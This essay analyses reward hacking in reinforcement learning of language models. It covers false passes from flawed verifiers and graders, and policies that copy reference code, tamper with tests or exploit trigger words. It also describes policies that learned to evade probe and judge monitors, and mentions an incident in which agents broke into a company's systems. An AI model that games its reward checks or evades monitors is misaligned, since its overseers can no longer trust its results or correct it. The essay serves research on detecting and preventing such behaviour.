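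The usual normalisation in group relative policy optimization would cancel either correction if the correction were applied first, so Cai and colleagues put the corrected values directly into the update. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the forward correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 41.1 with a rule-based checker to 43.1. Using a language model as the verifier gave 29.6.

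These corrections don't help against a false pass that always works. With the error rates above, such a response earns 1 before the backward correction, while correct responses average 0.8. After the correction, the false pass earns 1.29 and correct responses average 1, so the false pass still earns more. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy can exploit. Cai and colleagues made some errors depend on the format of the answer, but they used a hash function to choose which verdicts to reverse. Because a hash function scrambles its input, the policy had no practical way to learn how to make a wrong answer pass.

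### Errors that a policy can repeat

The condition TPR > FPR compares averages, and a rare behaviour barely affects an average. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of correct responses and rejects all incorrect ones except a kind that always passes. If this kind makes up one in a thousand incorrect responses, J (TPR − FPR) is 0.799, which looks excellent. But a false pass is rewarded more often than an honest attempt, so training makes it more common. J turns negative once false passes make up more than 80% of incorrect responses, and by then the policy has already learned to produce them. Passing every correct response would not solve the problem, because a correct response and a false pass would then earn the same reward.

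Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added errors to a verifier. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, whose answers a program can check exactly. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

Some false positives were much more harmful. In one setting, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was passing almost every wrong answer. This left little for the policy to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below the normal result. In other settings, the verifier passed any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6%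 under a correct verifier.

The words had different effects because the model learned different behaviour along with each one. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly still contained sensible arithmetic. To include "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and then invent its output. Training rewarded this whole pattern because it contained the word, and the pattern replaced the arithmetic.

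The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer led only to a plateau, but one that accepted them asymmetrically could cause a collapse even though it made fewer mistakes. Partly closing a loophole could therefore make the result worse.

Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in these experiments followed the product of how common the trigger was at the start and its conditional advantage, meaning how well responses with the trigger scored compared with the rest. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Making a false pass unreliable may therefore be enough when honest work succeeds more often than the false pass. But on a task the policy almost never solves, a false pass that works half the time is still the best way to earn reward.

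Some natural errors are also hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete programming tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points and performance on separate tests by only 0.20, but the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. But in another experiment, which used a judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

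### One false pass among eight attempts

Pass/fail rewards reinforce false passes especially strongly on hard tasks. Suppose a policy attempts a task eight times, failing honestly seven times and passing falsely once. The false pass has an advantage of 2.65, and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.38. The policy can learn nothing else from the group, because a nearly correct attempt gets the same reward as a hopeless one.

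Partial credit helps if it gives the honest attempts different scores. If they score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the advantage of the false pass falls to 2.04 and that of the best honest attempt rises to 0.75. Training still reinforces the false pass most strongly, but it now also reinforces the better honest attempts. If all seven get the same partial credit, whether 0.1 or 0.9, the advantages return to 2.65 and −0.38, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

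Without that division, equal partial credit for the honest attempts would reduce the false pass's advantage from 0.875, if they all earned nothing, to about 0.44, if they all earned 0.5.

A false pass is also reinforced less when other attempts at the task are correct. If four of the eight attempts are correct, three fail and one passes falsely, the false pass has an advantage of only 0.77, less than a third of its value on the hard task. Each of the four correct answers gets the same advantage. Adding easier tasks can therefore weaken the reinforcement of cheating, provided that the policy solves them often enough.

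An impossible task is the extreme case. It has no effect on training as long as every attempt fails, but once an attempt falsely passes, training on the task can only reinforce the behaviour that led to the false pass.

### Kernels that a weak model could not write

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, met this problem in a practical task. They trained a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, for tasks that already had a working version in the software library PyTorch. A kernel that gave wrong results scored 0. A correct one scored

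0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch version ÷ running time of the kernel)

The reward was graded for correct kernels but all-or-nothing for the rest, and the model produced 16 attempts per task.

In early experiments, smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, often cheated by returning the existing PyTorch version instead of writing a kernel. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model could not write a correct kernel, its hacked attempts were likely the only ones to earn a reward, and normalising the advantages then reinforced them disproportionately. If one attempt in a group of 16 earns a reward and the others earn nothing, its normalised advantage is 3.87.

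The scoring rule also gave models that could do the work a reason to copy. A copy should run about as fast as the original and so score about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that is correct but half as fast scores 0.8.

Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that could write more correct kernels from the start. But it sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the expensive ones in PyTorch, so they gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. They also considered it essential to mix easy and hard tasks, although their reason was that a model trained only on easy tasks soon stopped improving.

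Partial credit caused a different problem. When the researchers rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model focused on producing kernels that compiled, whether or not they worked. The researchers dropped these rewards and instead let the model revise each kernel over several turns, giving early attempts some credit for the scores of later ones. On 100 new tasks, the final model produced at least one correct kernel for 82%, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B before training.

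The account fits the arithmetic of the eight attempts well, but it does not come from a controlled test. Baronio and colleagues changed the model, the checks and the training method at different stages and did not measure how much each change reduced cheating.

### How common reward hacking is

Estimates of how common reward hacking is depend on what researchers count as hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) defines it as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but was not what the designer intended. This definition covers flattery and padding as well as false passes.

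Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark by Thaman that uses scripts to grade agents that work with software tools. In it, 13 leading models exploited the grader in between 0% and 22.3% of cases. They also cite Helff and colleagues, who found that one trained model listed answers instead of working out the rule on up to 74% of hard logic puzzles.

Other figures measure how often a false pass is available, whether or not a model would use it. Rajan tested a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. For 18.4% of the tasks, an automated attacker with one attempt found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With several attempts, the figure was 28.5%.

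These numbers can't be combined into an overall rate. Researchers often choose environments because they contain loopholes, and a model that finds one during an evaluation may not have learned to do so from its reward. Evidence from training is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents on long tasks.

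The problem may nevertheless affect the most capable systems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions reward hacking as one suggested explanation for recent incidents with frontier models. In one, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark.

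### Repairing the measure first

A false pass is a fault in the measure, and a coarser reward does not remove the gain from it. The obvious response is to repair the measure before changing the reward. Repairs can be cheap. Rajan's automated process fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60. Gupta and Joshi report that Thaman cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by hardening the graders, without reducing success on the tasks. In Zhang's experiment, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

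Stricter checks also reject some correct answers. Baronio and colleagues' rule would give 0 to a kernel that sensibly left one operation to PyTorch. Stricter checks are usually still worthwhile if the wrongly rejected answers are spread evenly. By the formula from Rad and colleagues, if a verifier rejected a fifth of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, a policy would learn at 89% of the normal speed on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time. Rejecting a whole category of good work is worse, because the policy then learns to avoid that category. A check that is simply wrong is worse still. When Rajan had language models write replacement tests, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

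Repairs also cover only known loopholes. One group trained a judge to reject the meaningless phrases that had made it accept wrong answers. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier training runs. But a new search found other phrases that made the improved judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

Training could also include a more trustworthy check at intervals, but experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that the check would have to be frequent. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the correct verifier on every tenth training step delayed progress where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the correct verifier on every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

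### Penalising suspected hacks

A designer can add a monitor that looks for cheating and penalises it, instead of repairing the verifier. Wong and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let a response interfere with the tests so that any program passed. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The researchers ran each setting ten times and counted a run as hacked if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones or if accuracy fell below half its starting level.

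The researchers used two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) and a much larger language model acting as a judge. Both were fairly accurate at first, but when the researchers simply penalised every response that a monitor flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. Policies trained with the judge finished only slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe finished slightly worse.

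The policies had learned to evade the monitors. They first exploited weaknesses that the probe had from the start. Later, their internal activations changed in ways that made cheating harder for the probe to recognise. With the judge, they produced more responses that cheated but looked legitimate. A monitor is a kind of verifier, and it can also give false passes.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some perfect labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Egashira and colleagues found the same difference between random and systematic errors, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much protection it will give.

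Even a monitor that nobody can evade may fail on hard problems. Wong and colleagues estimate that with a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, because the policy solved roughly 35% of the problems by the time hacking took hold. On a problem that it never solves, an honest attempt earns at most the 0.5 for compiling, so cheating would still earn more. Consistent with this, they also found that including easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor.

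A probe trained on examples of the actual cheating held up best. Wong and colleagues took the examples from three earlier hacked runs, and the probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, however, the policies' activations shifted away from what the probe could recognise, so longer training might have defeated it. A designer also has to know about a loophole and let some policies learn it before training such a probe.

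Wong and colleagues found that frequent or large penalties suppressed hacking but were more likely to teach evasion. Penalties also fall on some responses that don't hack, and running a large judge on every response makes training more expensive. The worst problem is that a failed monitor can leave the designer with a policy that cheats as often as before but is harder to catch. However, with redesigned monitors, some settings in two other environments (medical chat and biography writing) reduced hacking to its level before training.

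### Letting a model report an impossible task

Some tasks have no honest solution, perhaps because a file is missing or the tests contradict the instructions. Better monitoring would lower the expected reward for cheating on these tasks, but honest work would still earn nothing. A designer can let the policy report that a task is impossible, and reward it if a separate checker finds that the report is right.

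Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, six fail, one correctly reports that the task is impossible and one passes falsely. If the report earns 0.8, its advantage is 1.46, while the false pass gets 1.97. If the report earns 1, both get 1.73. Training still reinforces the false pass, but it now also reinforces the honest report. If the policy is initially more likely to report a problem than to fake a pass, the probability of an honest report also grows faster.

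Reports need checking, or they become another way to earn a reward without doing the work. If an unchecked report earned 0.3, a policy would do better to report every task it solved less than 30% of the time, including many it could learn to solve. It is easy to check a claim that a file is missing, but checking a claim that no program can meet the specification may be as hard as solving the task, so people would have to decide some cases.

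The designer could also have the policy estimate the probability that its report will be upheld, and subtract the squared error from its reward. A policy that estimates 90% loses 0.01 if the checker upholds the report and 0.81 if it does not, which discourages overstated confidence. It does not discourage pointless reports, because a policy that reports a solvable task as faulty and gives the report a 1% chance loses almost nothing. The designer would need to penalize rejected reports separately, but a large penalty would also deter a policy from reporting a real fault when it was unsure. None of the remedies in Gupta and Joshi's review works this way, so the effect on false passes during training still has to be measured.

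## What is learned, or done, when the reward says little or nothing

A policy cannot exploit a reward that ignores its behaviour, but such a reward also gives it no information about which behaviour is better. Pass/fail rewards have a milder version of this problem. Group relative policy optimization learns nothing from a group in which every response passes or every response fails. If the policy passes a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of such a group is

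p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a policy makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with probability p of success, the chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 92% when p is 0.01, 43% when p is 0.1 and under 1% when p is 0.5. It is also 92% when p is 0.99, but by then the policy has little left to learn from the task, so coarse rewards mainly hinder learning on hard tasks.

### Finding groups that teach something

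A designer can sample more attempts at each task. When p is 0.01, going from 8 to 64 attempts reduces the share of uninformative groups from 92% to 53% but takes eight times as much sampling. She can also discard uniform groups and keep sampling until she gets a mixed one, which at the same p takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts.

Choosing tasks of middling difficulty is usually more efficient. If every task has a pass rate between 20% and 80%, at most 17% of groups of eight attempts are all passes or all failures. The designer has to keep re-estimating the pass rates, because a task that was suitable at the start of training may soon be too easy.

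These remedies all use the measure to select tasks or groups, so they can also select false passes. If the designer resamples an impossible task until a group contains a pass, every group she keeps from that task contains a false pass. A pass rate of 50% is also ambiguous, because the policy may solve the task half the time or may have a trick that works half the time. Checking a sample of the passes by hand before choosing the tasks would help to distinguish real solutions from tricks.

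### Constant rewards and coin flips

A constant reward gives every response in a group the same score, so every advantage is zero. The policy cannot manipulate such a reward, but it also keeps its existing behaviour, including any tendency to cheat.

If a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, the policy cannot manipulate the reward either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that replacing the verifier with any other, which would include one full of loopholes, leaves the distribution of training outcomes unchanged. The proof requires that correctness does not influence any training decision, such as when to stop.

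Rewards assigned by coin flip still change the policy. In a group of eight responses, all eight flips agree less than 1% of the time, which is also how often all eight rewards match on a task that the policy solves half the time. The coin therefore produces advantages as large as those from a task of ideal difficulty, but they are unrelated to the quality of the responses.

For any group of responses, the coin's effects on the update cancel on average, because the opposite pattern of flips is equally likely and reverses every advantage. The policy's average performance can still change. Suppose a policy solves 10% of problems, and a random update is equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1. Its success rate becomes either 23% or 4%, which averages 13.6%. If the policy started at 90%, the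 same updates would lower its average to 86.4%. A small average gain from a low starting point may therefore result from random updates alone.

### Why random rewards raised test scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains than this example would suggest. In its experiments, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper also reports that several other misleading rewards, including rewards for wrong answers, each added at least 15 points. Unlike random rewards, rewards for wrong answers still depend on the response.

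Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains on MATH-500.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Repeated random updates could therefore favour whatever the model already did often, which for Qwen2.5-Math was reasoning in the style of computer code.

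Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by training the same model with and without clipping. Performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping gives no useful signal. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the unclipped part is random and mostly cancels out over time, whereas a small, consistent bias adds up. If the bias were a seventeenth the size of the noise and always pushed in the same direction, the accumulated bias would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, updates.

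Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards may have raised scores on MATH-500 simply by making the model better at recalling answers.

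Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs, but did not improve a smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may have seen the same test. The Qwen result suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because they also say that both the base model and the teacher show signs of contamination.

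Their own explanation is that accurate models have less to lose from random rewards. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, they define the damage as how much less a random reward favours the correct responses than an accurate reward would. On average it is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the average damage is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Its variance shrinks too, which fits the paper's observation that stronger models had smoother training curves. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only two responses are correct. The average damage always equals the total advantage that an accurate reward would have given the correct responses, so random rewards favour neither correct nor incorrect responses on average. The formula can therefore explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve.

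Their experiments do support a link with model strength. In training on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models improved steadily at first. Gupta and Joshi consider the whole question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### One model at different stages of its training

*Probe with Participation Trophies* varies how much training a model has had before the random rewards begin. Mao and colleagues mainly used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints (saved versions) from throughout its training. Its pretraining used mostly web text, and a later stage, mid-training, used selected material that included school-style mathematics problems.

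The researchers trained 37 of these checkpoints for 500 steps on computer-generated arithmetic problems, with four responses in each group. They ran each checkpoint four times with rewards for correct answers and eight times with rewards decided by coin flips, then tested it on 200 new problems. The table shows the gains for four checkpoints in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, coin flips | Best final accuracy, coin flips |
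|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 13.0% |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5% |
| End of mid-training | 20.5% | 78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. The model first learns from neither kind of reward, then only from correct rewards, and eventually it can improve with either. They call what further training can get out of a model its reachability, and argue that the model's current accuracy is a poor guide to it. For example, two pretraining checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one.

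The last stage is much less regular than the first two. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, coin-flip rewards raised average accuracy only from 18.5% to 22.2%, and more than half of the 96 runs ended below their starting accuracy. Accuracy reached 50% in a scheduled test in 35 runs, but only 15 of those runs ended at 50% or higher.

The researchers found a broadly similar order on programming problems, on questions about invented facts, and in another OLMo model. A smaller model, SmolLM2, learned from correct rewards at its last checkpoint but never gained much from rewards assigned by coin flip.

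### The same responses, two learners

If Chen and colleagues' explanation were complete, two models trained on the same responses with the same coin-flip rewards should improve about equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and both checkpoints then trained on each set with the same rewards. The researchers ran each combination 16 times.

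| Source of responses | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training learner gained more on average from both sets, so the quality of the responses cannot be the whole explanation. But the difference is less certain than the best scores suggest. Of six planned statistical tests, only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that, on the pretraining checkpoint's responses, the mid-training learner's accuracy changed more, whether up or down. The evidence that it improved more often is weaker. Mao and colleagues also point out that training on saved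 responses differs from the setting that Chen and colleagues analysed, in which the policy generates its own responses.

The scoring method also affects the result. Some models answered the question and then invented another one, and the main scoring method could pick up a number from the invented question. When the researchers ignored everything after the first answer, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%. On this measure, the pretraining checkpoint got worse on average, while the mid-training one still improved. Some of the apparent progress in mathematics may therefore be a change in how a model presents its answer or when it stops writing.

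### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also asked how much the prompts matter when the reward carries no information. They started from the checkpoint at the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and trained it with random tokens in place of the arithmetic questions. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning in one condition, and randomised the whole prompt in the other. They ran each condition 32 times with coin-flip rewards and tested every run on real arithmetic questions.

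With the instruction, the average fell to 17.5% and eight runs ended at 5% or below, but the best run reached 68.5% despite training on no real questions. Half of the runs with the instruction rose or fell by more than ten points. Without the instruction, the average stayed at 20.4%, no run finished above 23%, and none changed by more than ten points.

A likely reason is that the instruction leads the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning, which random updates then strengthen or weaken. Random text leads it to produce other kinds of output, and updates to those barely affect arithmetic. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the instruction, because the researchers also removed digits and task-related words from the fully random prompts. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, with final scores from 0% to 91.5% when the prompt kept the instruction and from 43% to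 51% when it did not.

### What the gap between best and average runs implies

In the experiment with identical responses, the run that finished at 80% was one of a set of 16 with a mean gain of 4.5 points. The other 15 gained only 0.4 points on average, and the median run in the set finished at 11.5%, below its starting accuracy of 13.5%.

The best run shows that the model could reach 80% without the reward indicating which answers were correct. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model can do. But a designer who trains one policy on coin-flip rewards should expect a result closer to the average or median, with a substantial risk of damage.

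She could train many policies and keep the best, but she would have to measure them to find it. The result would then depend on the measure, and she might select a policy that had drifted towards a false pass. Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information about the verifier. Those three bits can make a large difference, because the eight coin-flip runs from early mid-training finished between 2.5% and 77.5%.

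Random rewards also preserve skills poorly. In an earlier experiment, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for 50 steps, then switched to rewards decided by coin flip for 450. One run fell from 90.5% at step 100 to 3.0% at the end, and another fell from 78.5% to 1.0%. A constant reward would have left both policies unchanged after the switch.

### Teachers on fixed and test-based pay

Economists tested noncontingent pay in a large experiment in Indonesia, where a reform doubled the base pay of teachers who obtained a certificate. *Double for Nothing?* (De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2018) studied 360 schools. In 120 of them, chosen at random, eligible teachers got early access to the higher pay. These teachers became more satisfied with their income, reported less financial stress and were less likely to hold a second job. But after two and three years, their pupils had learned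 no more than pupils in the other schools, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest gains.

The linear wage contract predicts this result for a higher salary. Salaries in both groups of schools did not depend on results, so the experiment compares two levels of noncontingent pay and does not show that teachers on a fixed salary teach badly. To learn what schools lose by paying a fixed salary, researchers have to compare it with pay that depends on a measure.

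*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a programme in 100 Kenyan primary schools. Half of the schools could win prizes for their teachers, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, based on pupils' results in government exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams, but did not attend more often, set more homework or change how they taught. The programme seems to have raised the measured scores with little effect on what pupils learned more generally.

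Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh where teachers earned bonuses for improvements in their pupils' average test scores. The typical bonus was only about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in these schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in comparison schools. They also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus, so the scheme had not drawn effort away from those subjects.

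The Indian bonus rose steadily with improvement, while the Kenyan prizes went to the schools with the best or most improved results. The tests, the schools and the size of the payments also differed, so the linear reward may not explain the difference in results. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the Indian result suggests that rewarded and unrewarded teaching can support each other. Where they do, a fixed salary forgoes gains in learning without protecting the unrewarded teaching.

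### A laboratory test of incentive strength

Field studies cannot easily vary how well the measure matches true value. Nuno-Ledesma (2020), in *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, a preliminary paper, did so in a laboratory with 88 students. Each student chose two numbers, a and b, which represented effort on two tasks. Effort cost points, and a computer played the employer. The measure and the quality of the work, apart from random noise, were

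| | Measure | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Mild misalignment | 3a + 4b | 9.7a + 27b |
| Severe misalignment | 10a + 2b | 8a + 58b |

Half the students worked under each condition. Everyone played 16 rounds at a weak piece rate of 1.88 per point of the measure and 16 at a strong rate of 5.47, which came with lower fixed pay.

Under severe misalignment, the strong rate raised average effort from 19 to 50 on task A and from 5 to 13 on task B, which mattered most for quality. Quality rose by about 705 points, but the employer's profit fell by about 430 because the employer was paying mainly for task A, which added little to quality. The observed averages imply that profit went from a gain of about 270 points to a loss of about 160.

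In the experiment, a stronger rate increased effort on both tasks because effort on one did not make the other more costly and both counted towards the measure. In the home builder example, by contrast, any bonus makes the contractor abandon the unmeasured work. The experiment's result is ambiguous for a designer of training rewards. She does not compensate a policy for its effort, so the employer's main loss has no direct counterpart, and she would still benefit from the rise in quality. But she would lose quality if training on task A displaced learning on task B, which the experiment did not allow for.

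Under mild misalignment, replacing the strong rate with the weak one reduced quality by about 372 points and profit by 89, compared with a predicted fall in profit of 161. Profit fell less than predicted because students worked harder at the weak rate than was best for them, choosing about 8.5 and 10 instead of 5.7 and 7.5. This looks like unpaid motivation but may have been error, since the students lost points on average, though fewer in later rounds, and their extra effort benefited only a computer. No round had a flat wage, so the study cannot show what they would have done for a noncontingent reward.

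### Pretraining in place of motivation

When a reward is noncontingent, performance depends on what the agent already tends to do. In the fixed-wage result, it depends on the contractor's willingness to work and follow the homeowner's wishes. A teacher on a fixed salary may be guided by professional pride, habit and the head teacher's classroom visits. A policy's behaviour depends on what pretraining and earlier training have left in its parameters.

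The OLMo-2 experiments lend this comparison some support by showing that earlier training affects what happens when the reward is uninformative. But earlier training provides something closer to ability than to motivation. An able teacher may choose to do little, and more pay for results may change her mind. The early OLMo-2 checkpoint, by contrast, barely improved even when correct answers earned rewards, because it had almost no useful behaviour for the rewards to strengthen.

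Motivation also gives a person some direction when pay gives none. A pretrained model, by contrast, has learned from both good and bad work, and a constant reward doesn't favour either. Training the model to follow instructions may supply that direction, but the designer would then be relying on the rewards used in that earlier training, and the model could retain any manipulation they had reinforced.

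A teacher on the same salary for several years may still learn from experience or lose interest. A constant reward leaves a policy's parameters unchanged, so the policy gets neither better nor worse. Its effect is therefore more predictable than the effect of fixed pay on an employee, which is useful if the policy's existing behaviour is acceptable.

The comparison fails most clearly for random rewards. A teacher who found out that a coin toss decided her bonus would have no reason to change how she taught. A training algorithm cannot tell that a reward is random, so it updates the policy after every group with mixed rewards as if the rewarded responses were better.
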